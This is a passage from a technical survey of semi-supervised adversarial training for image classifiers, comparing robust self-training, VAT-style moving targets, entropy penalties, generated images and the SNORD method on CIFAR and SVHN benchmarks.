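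On CIFAR-10, adding unlabelled images to the training data raised the share of test images with guaranteed correct predictions within an ℓ2 distance of 0.435 from 58.6% to 63.8%. It also raised clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. The guarantee covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2/255, because changing all 3,072 values in an image by that amount gives an ℓ2 distance of about 0.435.

The SVHN results again show how little the extra labels contribute. These are certified accuracies in per cent:

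| Training data | ℓ2 distance 0 | 0.22 | 0.435 | 0.555 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core images only | 90.1 | 80.2 | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| With pseudo-labelled extra images | 93.2 | 84.5 | 69.7 | 59.5 |
| With truly labelled extra images | 93.6 | 84.9 | 70.0 | 59.8 |

These gains are the most secure evidence for robust self-training because no future attack can undo them. But the guarantees cover only perturbations up to a quarter of the standard ℓ∞ bound.

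### Irrelevant images

Carmon and colleagues took their unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, most of which show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. To find the relevant ones, they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these" and, for each CIFAR-10 class, kept the 50,000 images that it assigned to that class most confidently. They also removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 test images. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer still showed something else.

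In the Gaussian model, including irrelevant examples by mistake increases the number of unlabelled examples needed. If only a share α of them contains any signal, the average signal is multiplied by α while the noise stays the same, so the total number of examples must grow by a factor of 1/α². When half are irrelevant, one needs four times as many examples in total, including twice as many relevant ones.

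Carmon and colleagues tested whether the extra images need to be relevant by replacing some of their 500,000 images with random ones from the same collection. The benefit for adversarial training grew steadily with the share of relevant images. Using no relevant images gave almost no benefit but did no harm, while the gain was clear with half of them relevant and close to the full gain with 80%. Training for certified robustness was more sensitive, and sets with 20% relevant images or fewer gave worse results than no extra images.

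This tolerance seems to contradict the experiments in which foreign images pushed VAT and FixMatch below the supervised baseline. One possible reason for the tolerance is that the model also learns stability from the foreign images during adversarial training. Another is that half of each batch was still labelled CIFAR-10 images.

The source of the unlabelled images affects robust accuracy. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues with 4,000 labels, it fell from 54.1% to 48.6% when the 32,000 unlabelled images came from Tiny Images instead of CIFAR-10. The lower figure was still 16 percentage points higher than with no unlabelled images.

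### More images and larger networks

Adding more unlabelled images brings diminishing returns. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Carmon and colleagues, 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the benefit of 500,000. With only 40,000, adversarial training did slightly worse than the TRADES baseline. They attribute this to training settings that suited the larger sets better. Because they did not retune the training for each amount, they caution against extrapolating the trend.

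Uesato and colleagues found that too many images could even do harm. They combined all the CIFAR-10 labels with different amounts of Tiny Images data. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Network depth | Extra images | Clean | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 layers | none (TRADES) | 84.92 | 57.11 | 52.58 |
| 34 layers | 100,000 | 86.04 | 59.41 | 52.64 |
| 34 layers | 200,000 | 85.85 | 62.18 | 53.35 |
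| 34 layers | 500,000 | 78.34 | 58.04 | 48.99 |
| 106 layers | 200,000 | 86.46 | 63.65 | 56.30 |

The 200,000 extra images improved the 34-layer network by five points under the 20-step attack, but by only 0.77 points under the stronger attack. The AutoAttack results for the network of Carmon and colleagues show that gains do not always shrink this much, but they also show why a gain measured with a weak attack needs checking.

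The decline at 500,000 images is probably due to how Uesato and colleagues collected them. They kept only images whose original search terms matched a CIFAR-10 class. This left about two million candidates, half of them dogs, with too few deer and frogs. To fill the rarer classes, they had to accept less suitable images and duplicate some. Carmon and colleagues selected from the whole collection without using the search terms, and their 500,000 images helped.

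The last row of the table suggests that network size was another limit. With the larger training sets, the 34-layer network no longer resisted attacks even on its training images, so it was too small to make full use of the data. Tripling the depth raised accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack by three points.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and some theories treat this as unavoidable. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) argue that on images the drop is mostly due to too little training data. A perturbation of 8/255 does not normally change what a person sees, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the training set grew.

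A staircase function shows how adversarial training can reduce accuracy when there are few training examples. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the nearest whole number, so a straight line fits these inputs perfectly. Adversarial training also requires the output to stay the same slightly to the left and right of each training input, so the model has to learn a flat step there. A smooth curve fitted to only a few of these steps can be very inaccurate between and beyond them. Given enough examples, the model learns the whole staircase and becomes more accurate than the line.

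Pseudo-labels help because the straight line gives the correct output at every whole number. The line can therefore label new inputs, and the robust model can learn the missing steps from those labels. In this example, 1,000 unlabelled inputs removed most of the loss in clean accuracy.

Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) prove a more general result for linear regression without noise. In one example, a model has two weights whose true values are 1 and 0. The first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10. The labelled data provide no information about either weight, so ordinary training leaves both at zero. Robust training then adds one correct constraint, that the two weights sum to 1.

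| Training | Weights | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0) | 1.00 |
| With the constraint, smallest weights | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.75 |
| With the constraint and unlabelled data | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.09 |

The constraint is true, but imposing it makes the model worse. Training picks the smallest pair of weights that satisfies it, which puts too much weight on the highly variable second input. Robust self-training instead picks the pair whose predictions on unlabelled data are closest to those of the ordinary model. Because the second input varies so much in those data, changing its weight would move the predictions far from the ordinary model's.

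The theorem guarantees that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model that supplied the pseudo-labels, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The theorem assumes noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data.

At the standard perturbation bound, extra pseudo-labelled images recover only part of the clean accuracy that neural networks lose in adversarial training. With the loss function of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%, and adding the images raised it to 91.8%. At small perturbation bounds, robust self-training, which uses the extra images, gave a lower clean error than ordinary training without them at every training set size tested. This comparison slightly favours robust self-training, because the same images also improve ordinary training, raising its clean accuracy to 96.4%.

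The drop in clean accuracy can also disappear with other kinds of perturbation. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, supervised robust training slightly raised clean accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%, and increased robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%.

### Generated images

Few datasets have a large source of extra images like Tiny Images, but a generative model trained on the labelled set can produce more. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports that adversarial training with generated images performed much better than the best earlier results, and attributes this to the images' greater diversity. A generator can combine objects, poses and backgrounds in new ways, whereas crops and distortions only alter existing photographs.

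A generated image needs a label before it can enter adversarial training, and there are two ways to get one. One can generate images without specifying a class and let an ordinary classifier label them. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) does this with a classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the method is robust self-training with artificial images. The paper gives three conditions that together are sufficient for the generated images to help:

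- The classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels is accurate enough.
- The generator rarely produces images that happen to be adversarial for this classifier.
- The generator produces realistic images often enough.

The second condition matters because an ordinary classifier fails under attack. It can still label the images well if few of them contain harmful patterns, and there is no reason to expect a generator to search for them as an attacker would.

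The other way is to train the generator with class labels and then use it to generate images of a chosen class. An image generated for the class "cat" is labelled "cat". This is not a pseudo-label, because the label exists before the image does. Labelling errors come from the generator producing something else, rather than from a classifier misclassifying the image. Both approaches avoid new human labelling, but only the first provides evidence about pseudo-labels.

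*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports further gains from using better diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that high-quality generated images help adversarial training use computing power more efficiently, while low-quality images limit the benefit of a larger dataset.

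*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard test on the *RobustBench* leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28% at 8/255, nearly 16 points more than the 2019 network of Carmon and colleagues. Networks and training budgets have also grown since then, so generated images cannot account for the whole difference.

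Scale alone is unlikely to bring robust accuracy to 100%. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on large sets of generated images and found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself, because some perturbations within the 8/255 bound change an image so much that people misclassify it too.

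## Entropy penalties and moving targets in adversarial training

Robust self-training fixes its pseudo-labels before adversarial training begins. A simpler design takes the targets from the model during training, as VAT does, perhaps with an entropy penalty to keep the predictions confident. When Carmon and colleagues tested this design against a real attacker, it lost most of the benefit of the unlabelled images, and the entropy penalty made the results worse.

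### VAT with a PGD attacker

The experiment used the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the same 500,000 unlabelled ones as robust self-training. Let R(x) be the second term of TRADES, the largest KL divergence between the predictions for x and for any allowed perturbation of x. The objective is

minimise over θ: Σ −log p_y(x) over labelled images + β [ Σ R(x) over labelled images + w Σ R(x) over unlabelled images ] + λ Σ H(p(x)) over unlabelled images

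Here β is 6, w weights the unlabelled images, and λ weights the entropy term. Ten PGD steps within 8/255 replace VAT's single power iteration. An unlabelled image affects training only through R, which penalises unstable predictions, and H, which penalises uncertain ones. Like Miyato and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues added H to discourage uniform predictions.

They tuned λ on a fairly small network, a Wide ResNet 40-2. These are accuracies in per cent, with robust accuracy measured by their tuned PGD attack:

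| Training | Clean | Robust | Robust as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 81.3 | 52.1 | 64 |
| With unlabelled images, λ = 0 | 81.5 | 53.6 | 66 |
| λ = 0.1 | 77.9 | 52.9 | 68 |
| λ = 0.6 | 60.0 | 43.4 | 72 |
| λ = 3.0 | 19.1 | 15.4 | 81 |

Without the entropy penalty, half a million extra images raised robust accuracy by only 1.5 points. Every increase in the penalty's weight, λ, lowered both accuracies. VAT usually weights the smoothness and entropy terms equally, which here would mean λ = 6, but the model was already close to useless at λ = 3.

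The penalty destroyed the model's ability to classify ordinary images, but the results don't show that it made the model easier to attack. As λ rose from 0 to 3, the share of test images lost to the attack fell from 27.9% to 3.7%, and the model kept a larger share of its correct answers. That larger share isn't evidence of robustness either, because a classifier that gives every image the same label keeps 100% of its correct answers under attack.

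The penalty may in fact have pushed the model towards such a classifier. Consider two useless models for ten equally common classes. One gives every class a probability of 10%. The other always gives "cat" 91% and each other class 1%. Neither ever changes its prediction, so R is zero for both. If labelled and unlabelled images count equally, their average losses are:

| | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Total, λ = 0.6 | Total, λ = 3 |
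|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided model | 2.30 | 2.30 | 3.68 | 9.21 |
| "Cat" model | 4.15 | 0.50 | 4.45 | 5.66 |

Above λ ≈ 1, the "cat" model has the lower loss, so the entropy term removes one useless solution by favouring another. Counting the predicted classes would show whether this happened in the experiment.

VAT works much better with the entropy penalty in ordinary training than in adversarial training, probably because an ordinary network is nearly certain about most images. An adversarially trained network has to give similar predictions throughout the region an attacker can reach, and it remains uncertain about many images. The entropy gradient is strongest for these partly confident predictions.

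The penalty had a more mixed effect in the certified version, where Gaussian noise replaces PGD during training. A larger λ raised certified accuracy at large ℓ2 distances and lowered it at small ones. This fits how randomised smoothing computes its guarantee. If the model assigns a share s of an image's noisy copies to the winning class, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 · Φ⁻¹(s), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A share of 85% guarantees a distance of 0.26, and 99% guarantees 0.58. More decisive predictions therefore extend the guarantee for images the model gets right, even if there are fewer such images. Robust self-training was still better at every distance, whatever the value of λ.

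### Why fixed targets did better

On the larger Wide ResNet 28-10, Carmon and colleagues compared moving targets without an entropy penalty against the fixed pseudo-labels of robust self-training:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra images (slightly larger network) | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Moving targets | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Fixed pseudo-labels | 89.7 | 62.5 |

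They tried three ways to close the gap on the smaller network: treating the clean prediction as a constant (as VAT does), leaving the normalisation statistics unchanged on perturbed images, and varying w. None made a noticeable difference.

They suggest two explanations. First, the fixed pseudo-labels are already accurate, because the ordinary classifier that supplies them is right on 96% of test images, so keeping them fixed helps. Second, a robust model never becomes very accurate on clean images, so its own predictions make poor training labels. The moving-target model is wrong on about 17% of clean test images, roughly four times as many as the ordinary classifier.

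Label quality probably isn't the whole story, though, because adversarial training tolerated many wrong fixed labels in the experiments of Uesato and colleagues. (There are limits to this tolerance. On CIFAR-100, *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) reports that robustness fell by around 20% when the error rate of the pseudo-labels grew from 30% to about 50%.)

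The comparison changes the loss as well as the source of the targets. With a fixed pseudo-label, an unlabelled image contributes both a cross-entropy term and R, but with moving targets it contributes only R. Suppose the model comes to assign a probability of one third to each of the three classes, for both the cat photograph and its altered copy. R falls from 0.42 to zero, its minimum, even though the cross-entropy against "cat" rises from 0.41 to 1.10. Moving soft targets therefore train the model only to be consistent, while fixed labels also train it to classify. Carmon and colleagues hint at this when they say that accurate pseudo-labels provide "good direct signal".

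Fixed targets have remained the usual choice, according to *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025).

### Online targets

Moving targets looked better in the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, who call them online targets. For each unlabelled image, the loss is

max over allowed x′ of KL( p̂(x) ‖ p(x′) )

This is VAT's loss, again with the clean prediction p̂(x) frozen during each update, except that x′ is found with ten steps of PGD. They added it, with a weight of 5, to the ordinary adversarial training loss on the labelled images.

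Maximising the KL divergence directly worked less well than attacking the model's top class as if it were the true label. One likely reason is the random start. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 90% on the clean image and 92% at the starting point. Making the model even more certain of "cat" then increases the divergence, so the attack can begin by moving in a harmless direction. An attack on the label "cat" is always directed at lowering that probability. The parameter update still used the KL divergence as its loss.

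For comparison, the paper adapted VAT to the ℓ∞ bound by replacing its power iteration with a single FGSM step. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under a 20-step attack. The CIFAR-10 runs used 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images with a bound of 8/255, and the SVHN runs used 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images with a bound of 0.01. The figures for VAT and for online targets are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

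| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5 | 66.0 |
| VAT, one step | 39.0 | 81.3 |
| Online targets, ten steps | 45.4 | 82.9 |
| Online and fixed targets together | 54.1 | 84.4 |
| All labels known | 55.5 | 86.2 |

The stronger search added 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 but only 1.6 on SVHN, where the bound is less than a third as large and a single step has less room to overshoot. Fixed targets alone clearly beat online targets on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images. With fewer unlabelled images, or on SVHN, the two did about equally well.

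Combining fixed targets with the online term worked best, apparently because the fixed labels supply the classes while the online term limits overfitting. With fixed targets alone, the network resisted almost every attack on its training images by the end of training, a sign of memorisation. With the online term, robust accuracy on those images stayed below 80%.

Uesato and colleagues also saw the failure that an entropy penalty is meant to prevent. When they neither froze the targets nor added fixed labels, the model learned to predict a uniform distribution for the unlabelled images. Its accuracy was high on the training set but close to chance on test images, even without an attack. They warn that they examined this less carefully than their main results and that it may depend on their set-up.

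Carmon and colleagues also let gradients flow through both predictions, and their model kept 81.5% clean accuracy at λ = 0. The number of labels may explain the difference. A network can memorise 4,000 labelled images and make uncertain predictions on everything else, but this is much harder with 50,000. An entropy penalty might therefore be more useful with few labels than in their experiment, where the problem it addresses hardly arose.

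### Relabelling at every step

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use moving targets with hard labels. At every step, the current model's top class for the clean image becomes the label, and the model trains on a perturbed copy against it:

max over allowed x′ of −log p_ŷ(x′), where ŷ is the top class of p(x)

They justify this with a bound that splits the robust error much as TRADES does, with an extra term that shrinks as the labelled set grows. Unlabelled images can reduce the part of the bound that measures stability.

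For the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, they also prove a result that needs no pseudo-labels. The unlabelled points vary most along the line joining the two class means, so principal component analysis can find that line, and a single labelled example then shows which end belongs to which class. Their proof needs the number of unlabelled points to be proportional to the input dimension d, whereas self-training needs only about ε²√d.

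On CIFAR-10 they trained with 5,000 or 10,000 labels and used the rest of the training set as unlabelled data. These are accuracies in per cent at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by seven-step PGD:

| Training | 5,000 labels: clean | Robust | 10,000 labels: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 60.57 | 30.54 | 73.79 | 37.48 |
| With relabelling, seven-step attack | 60.46 | 33.54 | 73.35 | 42.48 |
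| With relabelling, one-step attack | 67.14 | 0.12 | 78.64 | 2.27 |

With all 50,000 labels, clean accuracy was 85.40% and robust accuracy was 49.99%. Relabelling left clean accuracy almost unchanged, so the whole gain in robust accuracy came from stability, as the bound suggests. With 10,000 labels, relabelling raised the share of correct predictions that survived the attack from 50.8% to 57.9%, close to the 58.5% reached with every label. The share rose because the model withstood more attacks, whereas in the entropy experiment it rose because the model made fewer correct predictions that an attack could overturn.

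Zhai and colleagues describe the one-step version as almost equivalent to VAT and take its failure as evidence that training needs a stronger attack. But in Uesato and colleagues' experiments, VAT gained 6.5 points of robust accuracy over training on labels alone. The two results may not conflict, because Zhai and colleagues also weakened the attack on the labelled images, so nothing in training resembled the test attack. Their result is better evidence against one-step adversarial training in general than against one-step targets for unlabelled images.

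This method also contains a form of entropy minimisation. If the attacker could not change the image, the loss would be −log max pᵢ, the ordinary pseudo-label loss, which rewards confidence. So rewarding confidence is compatible with a gain in robustness, at least at a modest weight. The best results came with a weight of 0.3 on the unlabelled loss, and it was hard to get training to converge above 0.5. We can't tell from the experiment whether rewarding confidence helped, because the same loss also enforces stability.

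### Soft labels weighted by adversarial loss

The method in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* avoids committing to a single label that may be wrong. For each unlabelled image, it attacks the model once for every possible label y and records the adversarial loss φ_y, which is the loss after the attack minus the price of the perturbation. Label y then gets the weight

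q_y = exp(λφ_y) / Σ exp(λφ_k), summed over all labels k

(This λ is unrelated to the entropy weight above.) If λ is negative, labels that the model can defend cheaply get more weight. Suppose the adversarial losses for "cat", "dog" and "horse" are 0.9, 1.4 and 3.0:

| λ | cat | dog | horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| −4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0002 |
| towards −∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

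The update averages the gradients from the separate attacks using these weights. The underlying objective includes an entropy term with the opposite sign to an entropy penalty, so it rewards uncertainty in the assigned labels to keep early guesses from becoming fixed.

Without an attacker, φ_y is the cross-entropy −log p_y, so q_y is proportional to p_y raised to the power −λ, which is the form used in label sharpening. Setting λ = −2 gives exactly the same target as sharpening at a temperature of 0.5. At λ = −1 the target is the prediction itself, and the unlabelled images have no effect on a classifier trained with cross-entropy. With an attacker, they have an effect even at λ = −1, because the loss for each label is computed at a different perturbed image.

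The paper also allows positive λ, which gives more weight to the labels with the highest loss. This pessimistic setting is for models poorly suited to the data, whose rankings of the labels are unreliable.

With ten classes, the method needs ten attacks per unlabelled image. A faster version attacks only the few labels with the lowest ordinary loss and often gave better results. On handwritten digits, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the method had lower error under attack than both ordinary pseudo-labelling and a robust method trained on the labelled images alone. It also beat VAT on SVHN under both attacks tested. On the other two datasets, it roughly matched VAT under one attack and did worse under the other. VAT was designed for clean accuracy, so matching it is a modest result. The experiments also predate AutoAttack.

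### Confidence in later adversarial training

More recent evidence comes mostly from supervised training. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) trained small student networks on adversarial examples, using the soft predictions of large, robust teacher networks as targets. The most robust teachers did not produce the most robust students. All figures are for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and overfitting is the drop from the student's best PGD accuracy to its final PGD accuracy.

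| Teacher's predictions on attacked images | Teacher's robust accuracy (%) | Student's robust accuracy (%) | Overfitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher entropy | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 |
| Higher entropy | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 |
| Lower entropy | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 |
| Lower entropy | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 |

A student of the same size trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46%, so students did worse with the confident teachers than with none. The teachers differ in many ways besides confidence, but in a second experiment Lee and Chung changed confidence directly by mixing increasing amounts of the true label into a good teacher's targets. The targets became more confident and more accurate, but the student overfitted more, and its predictions under attack depended steadily more on the particular training set.

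Their remedy weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the attacked copy, so images with very confident targets have little effect on training. With the 73.71% teacher, this raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.34%, compared with 44.94% for the best earlier distillation method. They argue that the deeper problem is a mismatch between the networks, because attacks that fool the student often leave a confident teacher's prediction unchanged. Low entropy would then be partly a symptom of that mismatch.

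Robust self-training seems to contradict these findings, because its networks did not overfit even though hard pseudo-labels are as confident as a target can be. But it used 550,000 training images, while Lee and Chung used 50,000. Soft targets may matter mainly when a network trains on the same few images often enough to memorise them.

Other results on confidence are mixed. In *RegMix* (2025), robust accuracy declined when the target distributions were adjusted to favour the correct class. But *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports gains from maximising a measure modelled on the standard deviation of the class probabilities. The ordinary standard deviation is zero for a uniform prediction and largest for a fully confident one, so maximising this measure resembles penalising entropy. However, the method uses attacked images with known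 labels, which prevent the model from becoming confident in an arbitrary class.

Confidence measured after training is an equally poor guide. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) finds that models often misclassify adversarial images with high confidence, and that entropy falls further as the attack gets stronger. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares small CIFAR-10 networks and finds that a network trained by reinforcement learning has higher entropy under attack than one trained normally or adversarially. The paper attributes this to small gradients with unstable directions, which keep an attack from building up a confident error. Such gradients are also symptoms of gradient masking, so entropy may be high only because the attack failed to find perturbations that exist.

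## Adversarial training with very few labels

Robust self-training takes its pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier trained only on the labelled images. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, such a classifier reaches 96% test accuracy. With 4,000 labels, it reaches 82% on CIFAR-10 and only 46% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, as Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) report in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*. The adversarially trained model then learns the classifier's mistakes along with its correct labels.

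### How label errors reach the robust model

A model's robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged. A model that has learned the wrong classes therefore has low robust accuracy, however stable its predictions are. Wu, Su and colleagues, in *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*, ran the combined method of Uesato and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 90 labelled images, or 0.2% of the training set. Clean accuracy was 31.8%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.9%.

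Uesato and colleagues found that wrong labels do little harm to adversarial training until they make up about 23% of the total. In the two-class Gaussian model, training with 23% of labels wrong takes 3.4 times as many examples as training with correct labels. It takes 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. Real labelling models may do more harm than these figures suggest, because mistakes in the Gaussian model average out. A classifier trained on nine pictures of cats tends to repeat the same mistake on many similar photographs, and adding more of those photographs doesn't correct it.

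Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and built training sets that varied in the number of pseudo-labelled images and the share of correct labels. With the number of images fixed, more accurate labels raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. Extra images helped if their labels were accurate but otherwise did harm.

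In the same study, a classifier trained on the 4,000 labels gave the right label to about 73% of the unlabelled images. More unlabelled images could not improve it, because it never trained on them. Zhang, Han and colleagues therefore proposed training two labelling networks and penalising disagreement between them on unlabelled images. To keep the networks from gradually becoming identical and no longer correcting each other, they also trained each one on adversarial examples built against the other. This raised the share of correct labels to between 80% and 90%, depending on the number of unlabelled images. The robust models improved too, although they were tested only with PGD.

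CIFAR-100 is harder. When the share of wrong pseudo-labels there grew from 30% to about 50%, Wu and colleagues measured drops of around 20% in robustness and around 30% in clean accuracy. These are presumably relative declines, since even full supervision gives a robust accuracy of only about 25%. With less than 10% of the labels, existing methods often started with more than 45% of their pseudo-labels wrong.

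Two later papers allow a rough check. Yang and colleagues tested robust self-training with 4,000 CIFAR-100 labels, using a supervised model to label the remaining data, and measured 14.65% accuracy under AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues used the same type of network but took their labels from FixMatch, and measured 26.18%. The two groups' code differs in other ways, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 11.5 points.

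### The three parts of SNORD

Wu and colleagues call their method SNORD, for "semi-supervised noise-aware online robust distillation". Its labelling model learns from both labelled and unlabelled images. They propose training it with FixMatch or ReMixMatch, and use FixMatch in their experiments.

The second change concerns the form of the targets. SNORD blends the labelling model's prediction p with a one-hot label y, which puts all probability on one class:

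ŷ = λp + (1 − λ)y, with λ = 0.5

For a labelled image, y is the true label, and for an unlabelled image, SNORD draws y at random using the class probabilities in p. If p for the cat photograph is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), the draw is "cat" about two times in three, and the target becomes (0.83, 0.12, 0.05). About one time in four it is "dog", and the target becomes (0.33, 0.62, 0.05).

The third change is that the labelling model keeps training. On CIFAR images, the robust model starts training after the labelling model's 128th epoch, and SNORD refreshes the targets after every five further epochs. Because these changing targets come from a separate, ordinarily trained model, SNORD avoids the problem Carmon and colleagues had when a robust model with mediocre clean accuracy trained on targets it produced itself. The robust model's loss is essentially that of TRADES, with ŷ in place of the true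 label.

The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, then accuracy under AutoAttack, both in per cent. All the methods use ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network. ACL and DynACL++ rely on robust pretraining, which a later subsection explains.

| Method | 0.1% of labels | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic self-training | 24.9 / 11.3 | 31.8 / 17.9 | 49.8 / 27.2 | 76.3 / 46.1 |
| ACL | 48.0 / 31.0 | 68.4 / 41.9 | 75.5 / 46.2 | 76.4 / 47.1 |
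| DynACL++ | 64.3 / 44.3 | 70.3 / 44.5 | 76.8 / 47.0 | 78.3 / 48.6 |
| SNORD | 71.7 / 47.1 | 76.8 / 49.7 | 80.6 / 49.5 | 82.7 / 49.1 |

On CIFAR-10, SNORD's robust accuracy doesn't rise between 90 labels and 4,500, although its clean accuracy gains six points. Label quality apparently no longer limits robust accuracy once there are 90 labels.

The label counts somewhat understate how much labelled data was used. Wu and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training images, about 5,000, as a labelled validation set, and kept the version of each model that resisted PGD best on it. For the run with 90 training labels, the validation set had more than 50 times as many labels as the training set. They also ran each setting only once. Two runs with 5% of the labels differed by about 0.1 points under AutoAttack, but with nine labelled images per class, the choice of images could matter much more,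 as it did for FixMatch with one per class.

On CIFAR-100, the shortage of labels still limits robustness. With 1% of the labels, or four to five per class, SNORD reached 19.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, barely above the 18.4% of DynACL++. With 2%, it reached 22.5% against 18.5%. On TinyImageNet-200, which has larger images in 200 classes, SNORD reached 16.7% with 20% of the labels and basic self-training reached 9.9%, while TRADES reached 17.35% with every label.

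### Nearly all of the gain comes from better labels

An ablation separates the three parts. The figures are again percentages:

| Version | CIFAR-10, 1% of labels: clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, 5% of labels: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised labelling model | 55.58 | 31.68 | 33.90 | 14.47 |
| FixMatch labelling model | 79.91 | 48.72 | 48.57 | 22.78 |
| FixMatch and blended targets | 81.81 | 49.09 | 49.84 | 23.13 |
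| FixMatch and continued training of the labelling model | 81.55 | 48.34 | 48.52 | 23.34 |
| All three parts | 80.60 | 49.47 | 48.29 | 23.42 |

Changing the labelling model accounted for 17.0 of the 17.8 points gained under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and for 8.3 of the 9.0 on CIFAR-100. Blended targets alone added about 0.4 points on each dataset. Continued training alone slightly lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100. With one run per setting, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

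The two smaller parts helped ACL more. Without labels from FixMatch, they raised ACL's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.18% to 48.16%. On CIFAR-100, they raised clean accuracy by eight percentage points but left robust accuracy at about 21.9%.

### Are the blended targets sharpened?

Wu and colleagues describe the blend as a way of bringing label sharpening and entropy minimisation into adversarial training, and they call λ a sharpening factor. For unlabelled images, the arithmetic doesn't bear this out. The random label y is "cat" with probability 0.665, "dog" with probability 0.245 and "horse" with probability 0.090, so its average is p itself. If training redraws y for every batch, as their description suggests, the average target is

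λp + (1 − λ)p = p

Cross-entropy is linear in its target. For any given parameters, the expected gradient is therefore exactly what the unsharpened prediction would give.

A single target is usually more peaked than p. When the draw is "cat", the target's entropy is 0.55 nats, compared with 0.83 for p. But when the draw is "horse", the target is (0.33, 0.12, 0.55) and its entropy is 0.95 nats, higher than that of p. The targets vary around p from draw to draw, but their average does not shift towards the top class.

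Always taking the top class would be genuine sharpening, because the cat photograph would get the target (0.83, 0.12, 0.05) every time. Wu and colleagues tried this argmax version on both CIFAR datasets, and it did worse than random draws.

SNORD's extra 0.4 points are thus no evidence that sharpening helps a robust model, and the argmax comparison is slight evidence against it. The experiment also doesn't show that the random draws themselves help. On unlabelled images the average target is p for every value of λ, so varying λ for those images alone would isolate the effect of the randomness. But in SNORD λ also controls the targets for labelled images, which don't use the true labels when λ = 1.

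The methods that raise confidence contribute to SNORD at an earlier stage, when FixMatch trains the labelling model on hard pseudo-labels. As a result, p is probably close to one-hot for most images before any blending. If the top class has a probability of 0.99, a random draw picks it 99 times in 100, so hard, soft and sampled targets are almost the same. This would explain why the blend matters so little, and it also means that blending can do little to correct a wrong label predicted with high confidence.

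Yang and colleagues found a larger effect from soft targets. With FixMatch labels and 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, their method reached 51.72% accuracy under AutoAttack with soft targets and 50.02% with hard ones. They used a temperature of 1.2 and tried only values from 1 to 1.4, so they didn't test sharpening, which requires a temperature below 1. Their temperature also divides the logits of both networks, so a robust model that matches its targets perfectly is as confident as the labelling model.

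### Robust pretraining

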